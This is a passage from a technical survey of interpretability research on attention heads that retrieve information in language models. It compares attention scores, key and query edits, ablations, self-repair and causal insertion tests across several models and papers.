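| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 35% |
| Query, plus keys of boxes and objects | −0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |

The attention shift is the change in the natural logarithm of the ratio of attention on entry *j* to attention on entry *i*. A shift of 2.66 multiplies this ratio by about 14, and a shift of 2.08 multiplies it by about 8. The answer shift is the change in the logit difference (entry *j*'s object minus entry *i*'s object).

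The last row is the strongest test. Suppose a matching label adds *m* to an attention score and a mismatch adds nothing. Before any edit, entry *i* matches, so the logarithm of the ratio is −*m*. After the query edit, entry *j* matches and the logarithm is +*m*, a shift of 2*m*. The key edit also gives a shift of 2*m*, because entry *j* now has the label that matches the query. With both edits, the query matches label *j*, which is now at entry *i*, so the shift is 0.

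An edit that merely damaged the head, or made entry *j* more attractive to any query, could pass either of the separate tests. Two such effects should add up when combined. In Gemma-2 9B the sum would be 4.74, but the measured shift was −0.12. Two unrelated disturbances seem unlikely to cancel so precisely, whereas matching predicts this cancellation.

The answer did not return fully to normal. The combined edit still moved it by 1.57 logits towards the other object, about three times as much as a random direction did. The estimated directions are only averages, and small changes in attention may have had other effects on later layers.

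The cancellation also doesn't show that the heads match an abstract label. Matching by content is an unlikely explanation, because the boxes and objects varied between prompts and their identities should have averaged out of the directions. But every entry with label *k* was also in row *k*, so the directions would include any signal that marks the row, and a head that matched row numbers could produce the same table.

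Shifting the box keys moved attention by 1.92, nearly as much as shifting all the keys, but moved the answer by only 0.04. Someone who measured only attention would have counted this edit as a successful redirection. Shifting the object keys moved both attention and the answer. Oh and Demberg suggest that the box positions help the heads select an entry, while the object positions contribute more directly to the answer.

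The two edits did not cancel out in the two Llama models. The next table compares the attention shifts across all four models and includes the shift expected if the two edits had independent effects.

| Model | Query edit | Key edit | Both edits | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | 4.74 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 0.86 |
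| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.38 |

The effects cancelled in Gemma-3 12B too, but they were small to begin with, so this is weak evidence. In the Llama models, the query edit did little, and the key edit moved attention by a similar amount with or without it. Oh and Demberg take this to mean that the binding information is mainly in the keys.

Lookup requires a key to match something in the query, and this interpretation doesn't explain the query's side of the match. A head that attended more to keys with one label, whatever the question, would show much the same pattern. Alternatively, the Llama queries may contain a label that the averages failed to capture. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method assumes labels combine linearly and could underestimate a mechanism that works differently. The heads might also use the name of the box, which the averaging was meant to remove.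 The box keys did behave as they had in Gemma-2 9B. Shifting them moved attention by 2.23 and 1.59 in the two Llama models, but moved the answer by only 0.06 and −0.02.

### A computed name against a row number

Oh and Demberg's prompts could not separate a label from a row because the two always agreed. Kale and colleagues made the name and the row disagree, in questions where the model has to work out the name first. In the donor story, the ball belongs to Alice, the fact in row 14 is that she is in the office, and the question is where the ball is. In the recipient story, the question is where a pen is, and the answer is the bedroom. In that story, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen and Carol is in the hall, and the fact about Bob is in row 14.

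Kale and colleagues copied the donor's state at the last position into the recipient. What the state contains determines which place should gain support:

- If it contains the answer already, the office should gain.
- If it contains the name "Alice", the garden should gain.
- If it contains a pointer to row 14, the kitchen should gain.

None of these accounts predicts the hall, so the change in its logit provides a baseline. The recipient doesn't include the location of the ball's owner, so the word "ball" alone can't identify the garden. This example uses names and places for readability. The main task used arbitrary three-letter keys and two-digit numbers in lists of 17 facts.

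Three tests were run on three hybrid models, at the input to the attention layer where the donor's answer gained the most. The rebinding test moved Alice to different places in the recipient and kept the donor's state the same. The row-mismatch test arranged the facts so that the donor's row contained a competing place. The third test, causal scrubbing, replaced the donor's state with one from another donor that shared only the name, only the answer or only the row.

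| Test | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding: the name's place ranked first | 86% | 71% | 67% |
| Row mismatch: the name's place ranked first | 39% | 35% | 28% |
| Scrubbing, only the name shared | 3.42 times | 3.18 times | 3.29 times |
| Scrubbing, only the answer shared | 0.62 times | 0.62 times | 0.61 times |
| Scrubbing, only the row shared | 0.47 times | 0.51 times | 0.52 times |

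Chance is 14% in the first two rows. The scrubbing rows give the factor by which scrubbing changed the odds of the name's place relative to the recipient's other candidates. Those odds more than tripled when the new donor had the same name, and fell when it shared only the answer or the row. The models must have relied heavily on the name.

The lower percentages for row mismatch suggest that the row also mattered. In Nemotron-H, the place paired with the name gained 1.13 logits over the baseline, and the place in the donor's row gained 0.36. A model may also use a transplanted name less effectively than one it has worked out from the prompt. When Kale and colleagues asked Nemotron-H directly about the name in the recipient, it ranked the right place first in 98.8% of cases.

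The relative effects of name and row differed between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, the name and the row gained almost the same amount, 0.86 and 0.87 logits. In Qwen2.5-14B, the row had the larger effect. Results from one model therefore do not reliably predict what the heads in another will match.

The name's effect peaked just before the model retrieved the answer. In all 12 models that Kale and colleagues tested layer by layer, the effect was largest at the input to the layer where the donor's answer gained the most, and it fell across that layer. In three hybrids where this was the last attention layer, the effect disappeared. Prakash and colleagues saw a similar change, from a pointer to a retrieved word.

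The eight-head test, which applied the transplant's changes in only eight selected heads of that layer, also worked in Nemotron-3 Nano, reproducing 93% to 96% of the effect. In each model, the selected heads reproduced more of the effect than any random set of eight tested. Holding all the heads in the layer at their original outputs removed the effect in Nemotron-H and Granite-H, but left 36% to 39% of it in Nemotron-3 Nano, which has a later attention layer.

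The transplant changed only the last position, so the keys and values for the recipient's facts stayed the same, and the eight heads must have responded mainly through their queries. In effect, the test edits the queries of a small group of heads. In the rebinding test, the same query returns a different place when the recipient pairs the name with a different place.

### Slot swaps and attribute swaps

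A head can also help with retrieval by passing on a label instead of the answer. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, designed two patches to distinguish these roles. They trained small transformers from scratch, with the same shape as GPT-2 small, on sequences of two pairs followed by a query. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice", for example, the answer is "friendly". The actual training data used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a model could not memorise the answers.

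Both patches take a head's output at the final "Alice" in this sequence and insert it into a recipient. The pairs swap positions in one recipient, and only their attributes are swapped in the other.

| Patch | Recipient | Usual answer | If the head passes on a slot label | If the head passes on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot swap | Bob tall Alice friendly Alice | friendly | tall | friendly |
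| Attribute swap | Alice tall Bob friendly Alice | tall | tall | friendly |

In the slot swap, the right answer is the same in both sequences. But if a head passes on "first slot", the answer should change to "tall", which is in the recipient's first slot. In the attribute swap, the queried name is in the first slot both times, so patching in a slot label changes nothing, but patching a head that has already retrieved "friendly" should carry that word into the recipient. Neither patch would detect a head that passes on only the name "Alice", because the name is the same in the donor and both recipients.

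The slot swap identified two heads in the first layer (layer 0, heads 3 and 6). The attribute swap identified heads in layers 2 to 6, with the largest effect in layer 5. Li and Webb then compared the outputs of the two layer 0 heads across many prompts. Their outputs were similar when the queried name was in the same slot, even if the words differed, and dissimilar when the same name was in another slot. The layer 0 heads therefore seem to represent the slot, and the later heads retrieve the word.

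The first-layer heads may still match by content. They receive only token and position embeddings, so the simplest way for them to find the slot of "Alice" is to match the final "Alice" to the earlier one and pass on the earlier one's position. Duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small do something similar for repeated names. So a model could use content to find a label and then the label to find the answer. Each slot had a fixed position in these sequences, so patching can't show whether the label is anything more than that position.

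Li and Webb also swapped labels at the query position by subtracting the average state for one slot and adding the average for the other. When tokens could serve as either names or attributes, this switched the answer in 100% of cases. When every token had only one role in training, the switch rate fell to 44%, and with a vocabulary of only five tokens it was 23%. Varied training data made models more likely to use labels that did not depend on particular words.

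They got the same 100% switch rate in a network made only of MLP layers, which has no attention heads. Exchanging labels in a model's overall state can therefore redirect its answers even when retrieval doesn't use attention. To show that a head matches labels, an experimenter has to edit that head's own queries and keys, as Oh and Demberg did for their group of heads.

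## Heads that attend correctly but fail causal tests

Two papers from 2019 disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit the reply with separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model, so an attention pattern can be plausible without being faithful.

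A head that does a lookup could also produce Jain and Wallace's result. If "mango" and "pear" were both paired with "wood", moving all of the head's attention from one entry to the other would not change the head's output.

A single head can attend to the right entry but fail a causal test for several reasons. It may write nothing useful. Its effect may depend on attending to the right position but not on the content there. Or it may retrieve the answer, but removing it changes little because other heads can retrieve it too.

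### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that fetch information from long texts. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, then asked the model about it. Researchers call the hidden sentence the needle. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two things are true: the position it attends to most is in the needle, and the token there is the one the model is writing. The retrieval score is

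$$\text{retrieval score}=\frac{\text{needle tokens credited to the head}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}$$

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads passed, and 45% to 73% scored exactly 0.

This test is stricter than the prefix-matching score because it requires the attended token to appear in the model's answer. But it doesn't establish which head put the token there, so a head that attends to "sandwich" gets the full score even if a different head copies the word.

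### Scoring what a head writes

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* proposes a score that includes the head's output. Let $\alpha_j$ be the head's attention weight on position *j*, $v_j$ the value vector there, and *u* the unembedding vector of the correct answer token. Position *j* then contributes

$$\phi_j=\alpha_j\,u^{T}W_O v_j$$

to the answer's logit, if we ignore the final normalisation and anything that later layers do. For a needle of *n* tokens in a text of *N* tokens, the score is

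$$S=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}}\phi_j$$

averaged over the answer tokens that the model gets right. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle.

The paper gives an invented example with a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text. The needle contributes 4.7 logits to the answer and the rest of the text contributes 58.3. Twelve average tokens from the rest would contribute only 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. This is a high score, even though more than 90% of the head's contribution to the answer comes from outside the needle. A high score means that the needle contributes an unusually large amount for its length, but the rest of the text may still determine most of the head's output.

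The two scores agree for an ideal copying head on a literal question. The paper proves this under three assumptions:

- The head writes the unembedding vector of whatever token it reads.
- The unembedding vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular.
- Almost all the attention is on one position.

Such a head raises the answer's logit only if it attends to the answer token, and the retrieval score also counts these cases.

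The retrieval score can miss a lookup when the answer isn't the word that the head attends to. In the paper's example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" in the needle and raises the logit of "Yuki", the name that answers the question. This adds nothing to the head's retrieval score. But the head could still be looking up the name if earlier layers had copied it to the position of "Eiffel Tower". On NoLiMa, a benchmark of such non-literal questions, the best head's retrieval score was 0.03, compared with 0.97 on literal ones.

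To compare the scores causally, the researchers ablated the 50 top-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B and measured how much the model's answers on NoLiMa overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the 50 heads were chosen | Overlap after ablation |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score on non-literal questions | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score on literal questions | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
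| Logit contribution | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the overlap between 0.358 and 0.402, regardless of how many were removed. Removing the same 50 logit-contribution heads also reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, while arithmetic and recall of memorised facts stayed near their usual levels.

The fourth row of the table uses the same contrast between the needle and the rest of the text as the last row, but with attention weight alone in place of logit contribution. Moving from the retrieval score on non-literal questions to this contrast lowered the overlap by 0.189, and adding what the heads write lowered it by a further 0.148. So more than half of the improvement came from a better use of attention. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better than logit contribution. Ablating the 20 heads selected this way left an overlap of 0.118,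 compared with 0.369 for logit contribution.

The ablation was closer to a query edit than to a deletion. The researchers replaced each head's query with its average and left the keys and values alone, which stopped the head from adapting its attention to the question. The result is therefore evidence that where these heads attend matters. But an average query doesn't target any particular content, so the edit can make retrieval fail but can't redirect it.

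Removing any heads that push towards the answer might damage performance, so as a control the researchers ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as pushing towards the answer from outside the needle. Performance hardly changed. This partly addresses the concern, but a head can also get a negative score by reading the needle and lowering the answer's logit, much as L10H7 suppresses the words it matches in GPT-2 small. Some of the control heads may therefore not have pushed towards the answer at all.

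A head with a low score may still write something useful. Llama-3-70B appears to retrieve an order mark and only later use it to find the word "coffee". A head that returned the mark would score near zero, since the mark isn't a word in the answer. The same applies to the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that pass on a panel's location. Oh and Demberg's box-key edit moved attention but not the answer, though the heads may still have been passing on something that a logit difference couldn't detect.

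### Two attention scores that disagree

Scores can disagree even when both measure only attention. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid a random five-character passphrase in passages from old books and asked four models to recall it. One score measured how often, just before the answer, a head attended most to a position in the passphrase. The other measured attention from the answer's tokens back to the passphrase. In OLMo-2-7B, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54.

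The lists of top heads differed more than this suggests. Of the heads on either list, 47% were on both in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. A correlation would mean little in the Qwen model, because 86% of its heads scored exactly zero.

The two scores measure attention from different positions, which may explain much of this. Just before the answer, the model has to find the passphrase. Once it has written the first character, a head could find the next character by induction. A model could use different heads for these two jobs, and both groups would be retrieving something. A causal test that covers only the first token of the answer could then show no effect for the second group.

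### When the position matters but its content may not

Blocking a key can show that a head depends on a position, but a lookup also depends on what is stored there. *Characterize Then Distill* tested both kinds of dependence for a head in Qwen3-14B. The model had to choose diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries from a list of 5,651 in the prompt. It wrote each code piece by piece, so if its reasoning had already mentioned N18.1 and it was now writing N18.9, it did not choose between the two until the last digit.

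At such points, head L30H11 put 0.33 of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code and 0.13 on earlier mentions of the code being written. Random heads put 0.02 on the similar code. Blocking the head's attention to the similar code removed its whole effect on the choice, while blocking a matched set of other positions removed none of it. The earlier mention was a rejected option in only 35% of cases, and most of the other cases were lists of codes, so these results don't establish that the head rereads a rejected option in order to avoid it.

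The researcher then edited the text, replacing the earlier mention with either a filler or another code. Both edits weakened the model's preference for the digit it had written, and their effects didn't detectably differ. The paper concludes that this doesn't establish that the head uses the similar code's identity, because the edits may just have disturbed the text.

That caution seems right, but the lack of a difference between the filler and the unrelated code isn't evidence against the head using the earlier code's identity, because both accounts predict it. If the head relies on the earlier code being N18.1, both replacements remove that information and should weaken the preference. Both should also weaken it if any disturbance at that position does.

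A more specific edit could separate them, such as replacing N18.1 with N18.3 and leaving everything else unchanged. A head that responds to the identity of the earlier code should change its effect on "3" relative to "1", while a head that responds only to the presence of a code there should not. Patching only the value of L30H11 would test that head rather than the whole model.

### Self-repair

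A head can also retrieve the right answer but seem unimportant because later parts of the model compensate for its removal. Researchers call this self-repair. The best-known example is the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues suspected dropout had encouraged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

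The study compared two measures of an edit's effect. The *direct effect* is the change in the answer's logit when we edit a component's output and hold everything else at its original value. The *total effect* is the change after all later layers have responded to the edit. In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though the damage could have spread through later layers.

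For example, on a prompt where attention layer 18 strongly supported the answer, replacing that layer's output with output from other prompts made attention layer 20 support the answer more strongly. Late MLP layers normally suppress the most likely word, and they did so less when that word had less support. Over 1,209 factual prompts, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers.

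McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

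Not all of this comes from other heads taking over. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the final residual stream to a standard size. A head that supports the answer usually writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The rescaling then enlarges everything that is left. If *S* is the size of the stream before the removal and *S*′ its size after, then with no other response from the model,

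$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in size offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other head behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Setting the head's output to zero can make the problem worse. Zeroing one head in Pythia-160M often raised the answer's logit even though the head had been supporting the answer.

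Rescaling multiplies each logit's difference from the average logit by the same factor. It can change the size of the gap between two answers, but not which answer has the higher logit. A key swap that redirects a head therefore has another advantage over an ablation that only removes it.

Other parts of the model can still repair the effect of a swap, by an amount that is hard to predict. Rushing and Nanda found that the repair for a single head varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They also report, though only anecdotally, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, a failed ablation test is stronger evidence against a supposed induction head than against a supposed name mover.

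Backup heads are especially easy to miss because they may do nothing in an ordinary run. Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the main name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. The backups seem able to do the task, but they usually act after earlier heads have already done it.

### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

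A head that retrieves only in certain contexts will look weak when results are averaged over many contexts. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B that were active in every context they tried. Other retrieval heads responded only to certain phrases. When the researchers masked some of the strongest heads, the model might mention the sandwich from the needle, the sentence it had to retrieve, but leave out Dolores Park. This suggests that different heads retrieved different parts of the needle.

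Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same criterion to one generated token at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads met it at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. The overlap between the active heads at each step and a fixed list of the 20 heads that scored best on average was 0.35, again measured as shared heads divided by all the heads in either set. With a fixed list of 100 heads, it was 0.12. They conclude that the active heads are not simply drawn from a slightly larger fixed set.

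The active heads change from step to step, but mostly within a stable group that makes up about a tenth of the model's heads. On this measure, the overlap between a set of 13 heads and a set of 100 can't be higher than about 0.13, even if the larger set contains every head in the smaller one. An overlap of 0.12 therefore means that nearly all the active heads at a typical step were among the top 100. Similarly, an overlap of 0.35 with the shorter list corresponds to roughly eight or nine of the 13.

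To test whether these heads mattered, Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find the active heads, masked them, and ran the step again. This reduced accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. Masking 20 active heads reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.0 to 0.0. Other heads from the fixed list became active in response, but they did not restore the correct answer.

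Their procedure had an advantage because it chose heads after the model's next token was known. Some heads on the fixed list were inactive at that step, so masking them could not have had much effect. The result is good evidence that the active heads were necessary when they were active, but it doesn't show that the others can't retrieve. For example, Elhelo and Geva's L8H11 copied names far more reliably after two examples, so it would pass or fail the same test depending on the prompt.

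A head's importance can also depend on which other heads are available. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) gave each head in four Llama models a gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates twice to preserve performance on a task, once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to remove them. A head helps if its gate stays open in both runs, and is irrelevant if its gate opens in the first and closes in the second.

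Ten training runs began from different starting points. Across the tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but on grammar tasks, no more than 1.5% of heads helped in every run. The models contained several sets of heads that overlapped little and could each do the task, so whether a head counted as necessary depended on which set the training had kept.

### Telling a redundant retriever from a head that retrieves nothing

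Suppose three heads can attend to "wood" in the mango prompt. Head A adds 2 to the logit of "wood". Head B is a backup that adds 2 only when A's contribution is missing. Head C attends to "wood" but writes nothing useful. Removing any one head leaves the answer's logit unchanged, but other tests distinguish the three.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in an ordinary run | 2 | 0 | 0 |
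| Remove this head alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it after removing the other two | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Insert its ordinary output into a prompt with no mango entry | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert its output from a run without A | – | 2 | 0 |

The direct effect takes little compute to measure and identifies A straight away. It misses B and would also miss any head that passes a label or location to later heads. An experimenter can look for B by removing A and checking which heads' direct effects rise.

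Joint removal finds both A and B, but large removals can break a model for unrelated reasons. In *Characterize Then Distill*, ablating the 40 best-ranked heads for choosing the first letter of a diagnosis code removed 1.24 times the model's preference for that letter, enough to reverse it. Ablating the 40 worst-ranked heads removed 0.89 of the preference, although smaller groups from the bottom of the ranking had opposed the choice. Ablating 40 random heads removed only 0.04. Some of the worst-ranked heads probably matter for almost anything the model writes, so random heads are not a sufficient control.

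Inserting the heads' outputs into another patient's summary separated the two groups much better. The 40 best-ranked heads restored 0.86 of the original preference, while the 40 worst-ranked heads moved the model a further 0.30 away from it. Eight of the 1,600 heads were enough to restore 0.67.

Insertion can also miss a head that works only in combination with others. For the choice between similar codes, inserting the top three heads restored only 0.05 of the preference, but inserting the top eight restored 0.69. A successful insertion shows only that the output carries the answer, not how the head found it, so testing the matching still requires a key swap.

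*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads by logit contribution and also by the effect of inserting each head's output into a run without the needle. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. One explanation the paper offers is redundancy, since parallel heads might compensate for the loss of a single head.

It seems more likely here that later layers cancelled some of the contributions, or that the heads had to act together, than that redundancy hid their effects. The paper also considers cancellation as an explanation for several heads in the first layer of Gemma-3-12B that scored highly by logit contribution alone. Redundancy can hide a head's effect when an experimenter removes the head, but in a run without the needle, a parallel head has nothing to retrieve, so it can't already be supplying the answer. In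 the table above, A passes the insertion test even though it has a backup.

### Where attention and causal tests agree

Despite these failures, attention is a useful guide to which heads retrieve. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. It scored every head in four models by inserting the head's output into a prompt where the head had nothing to copy.

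The donor prompt for the *token copying score* repeats a sequence of random tokens and stops where the model should copy the next token. The recipient prompt has different random tokens in place of the first copy, so the correct next token appears nowhere in it. Feucht and colleagues insert one head's output from the donor into the recipient and measure how much the probability of that token rises.

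The *concept copying score* uses words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Researchers insert the head's output at the position just before the word, then give the model "w" and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises. A head that copied only the next token would have supplied "w", so a rise in the probability of "ax" suggests that the head's output carried information about the whole word.

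They compared these scores with attention in Llama-2-7B, weighting attention by the length of each value vector to reduce the influence of default tokens that carry little information. Token copying had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token, the usual prefix-matching test. Concept copying had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. Attention therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in token copying and 19% in concept copying, which is enough to narrow down a search but not to establish what a single head does. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, too, the head with the most attention wasn't always the one with the largest causal effect.

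Ablating the top token copiers left the model unable to repeat nonsense, but it could still translate words. Ablating the top concept copiers made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still repeat nonsense. Removing either group left the model's ability to copy ordinary English words largely intact, because the other group could still copy them. An experimenter who tested only English copying might have concluded that neither group of heads copied anything.

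Masking retrieval heads also damages recall, as their attention would suggest. Wu and colleagues masked the 20 heads with the highest retrieval scores in their long-context Llama-2-7B, and the model scored 63.6 at finding the needle, compared with 94.7 after masking 20 random heads. When Bayram masked 87 retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The size of the drop depends on what remains, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy survived the removal of a block that helped to select the entry. A model that still has most of its retrieval heads can often find much of the needle.

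Bayram also disrupted the matching more directly. In models that encode position by rotation, some components of the query and key vectors turn quickly as the distance between tokens grows, and others turn slowly. The slow components change little over long distances, so they are well suited to matching content far back in the text. Zeroing the 32 slowest of 128 components in the retrieval heads cut recall from 1.00 to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random components left it at 0.98, and zeroing the slow components in other heads from the same layers had no effect. This is good evidence that the heads need their queries and keys to retrieve the passphrase, but the edit made retrieval fail rather than redirecting the heads to another entry.

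Attention patterns and causal tests agreed most closely in very small models. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to close nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. At each closing bracket, the second layer's head put about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. On the harder versions of the task, masking that one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. Because the layer had only one head, no parallel head could compensate.

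Sharma and colleagues trained four models of the same size to make a verb agree with its subject. Masking attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance performance, but not the fourth.
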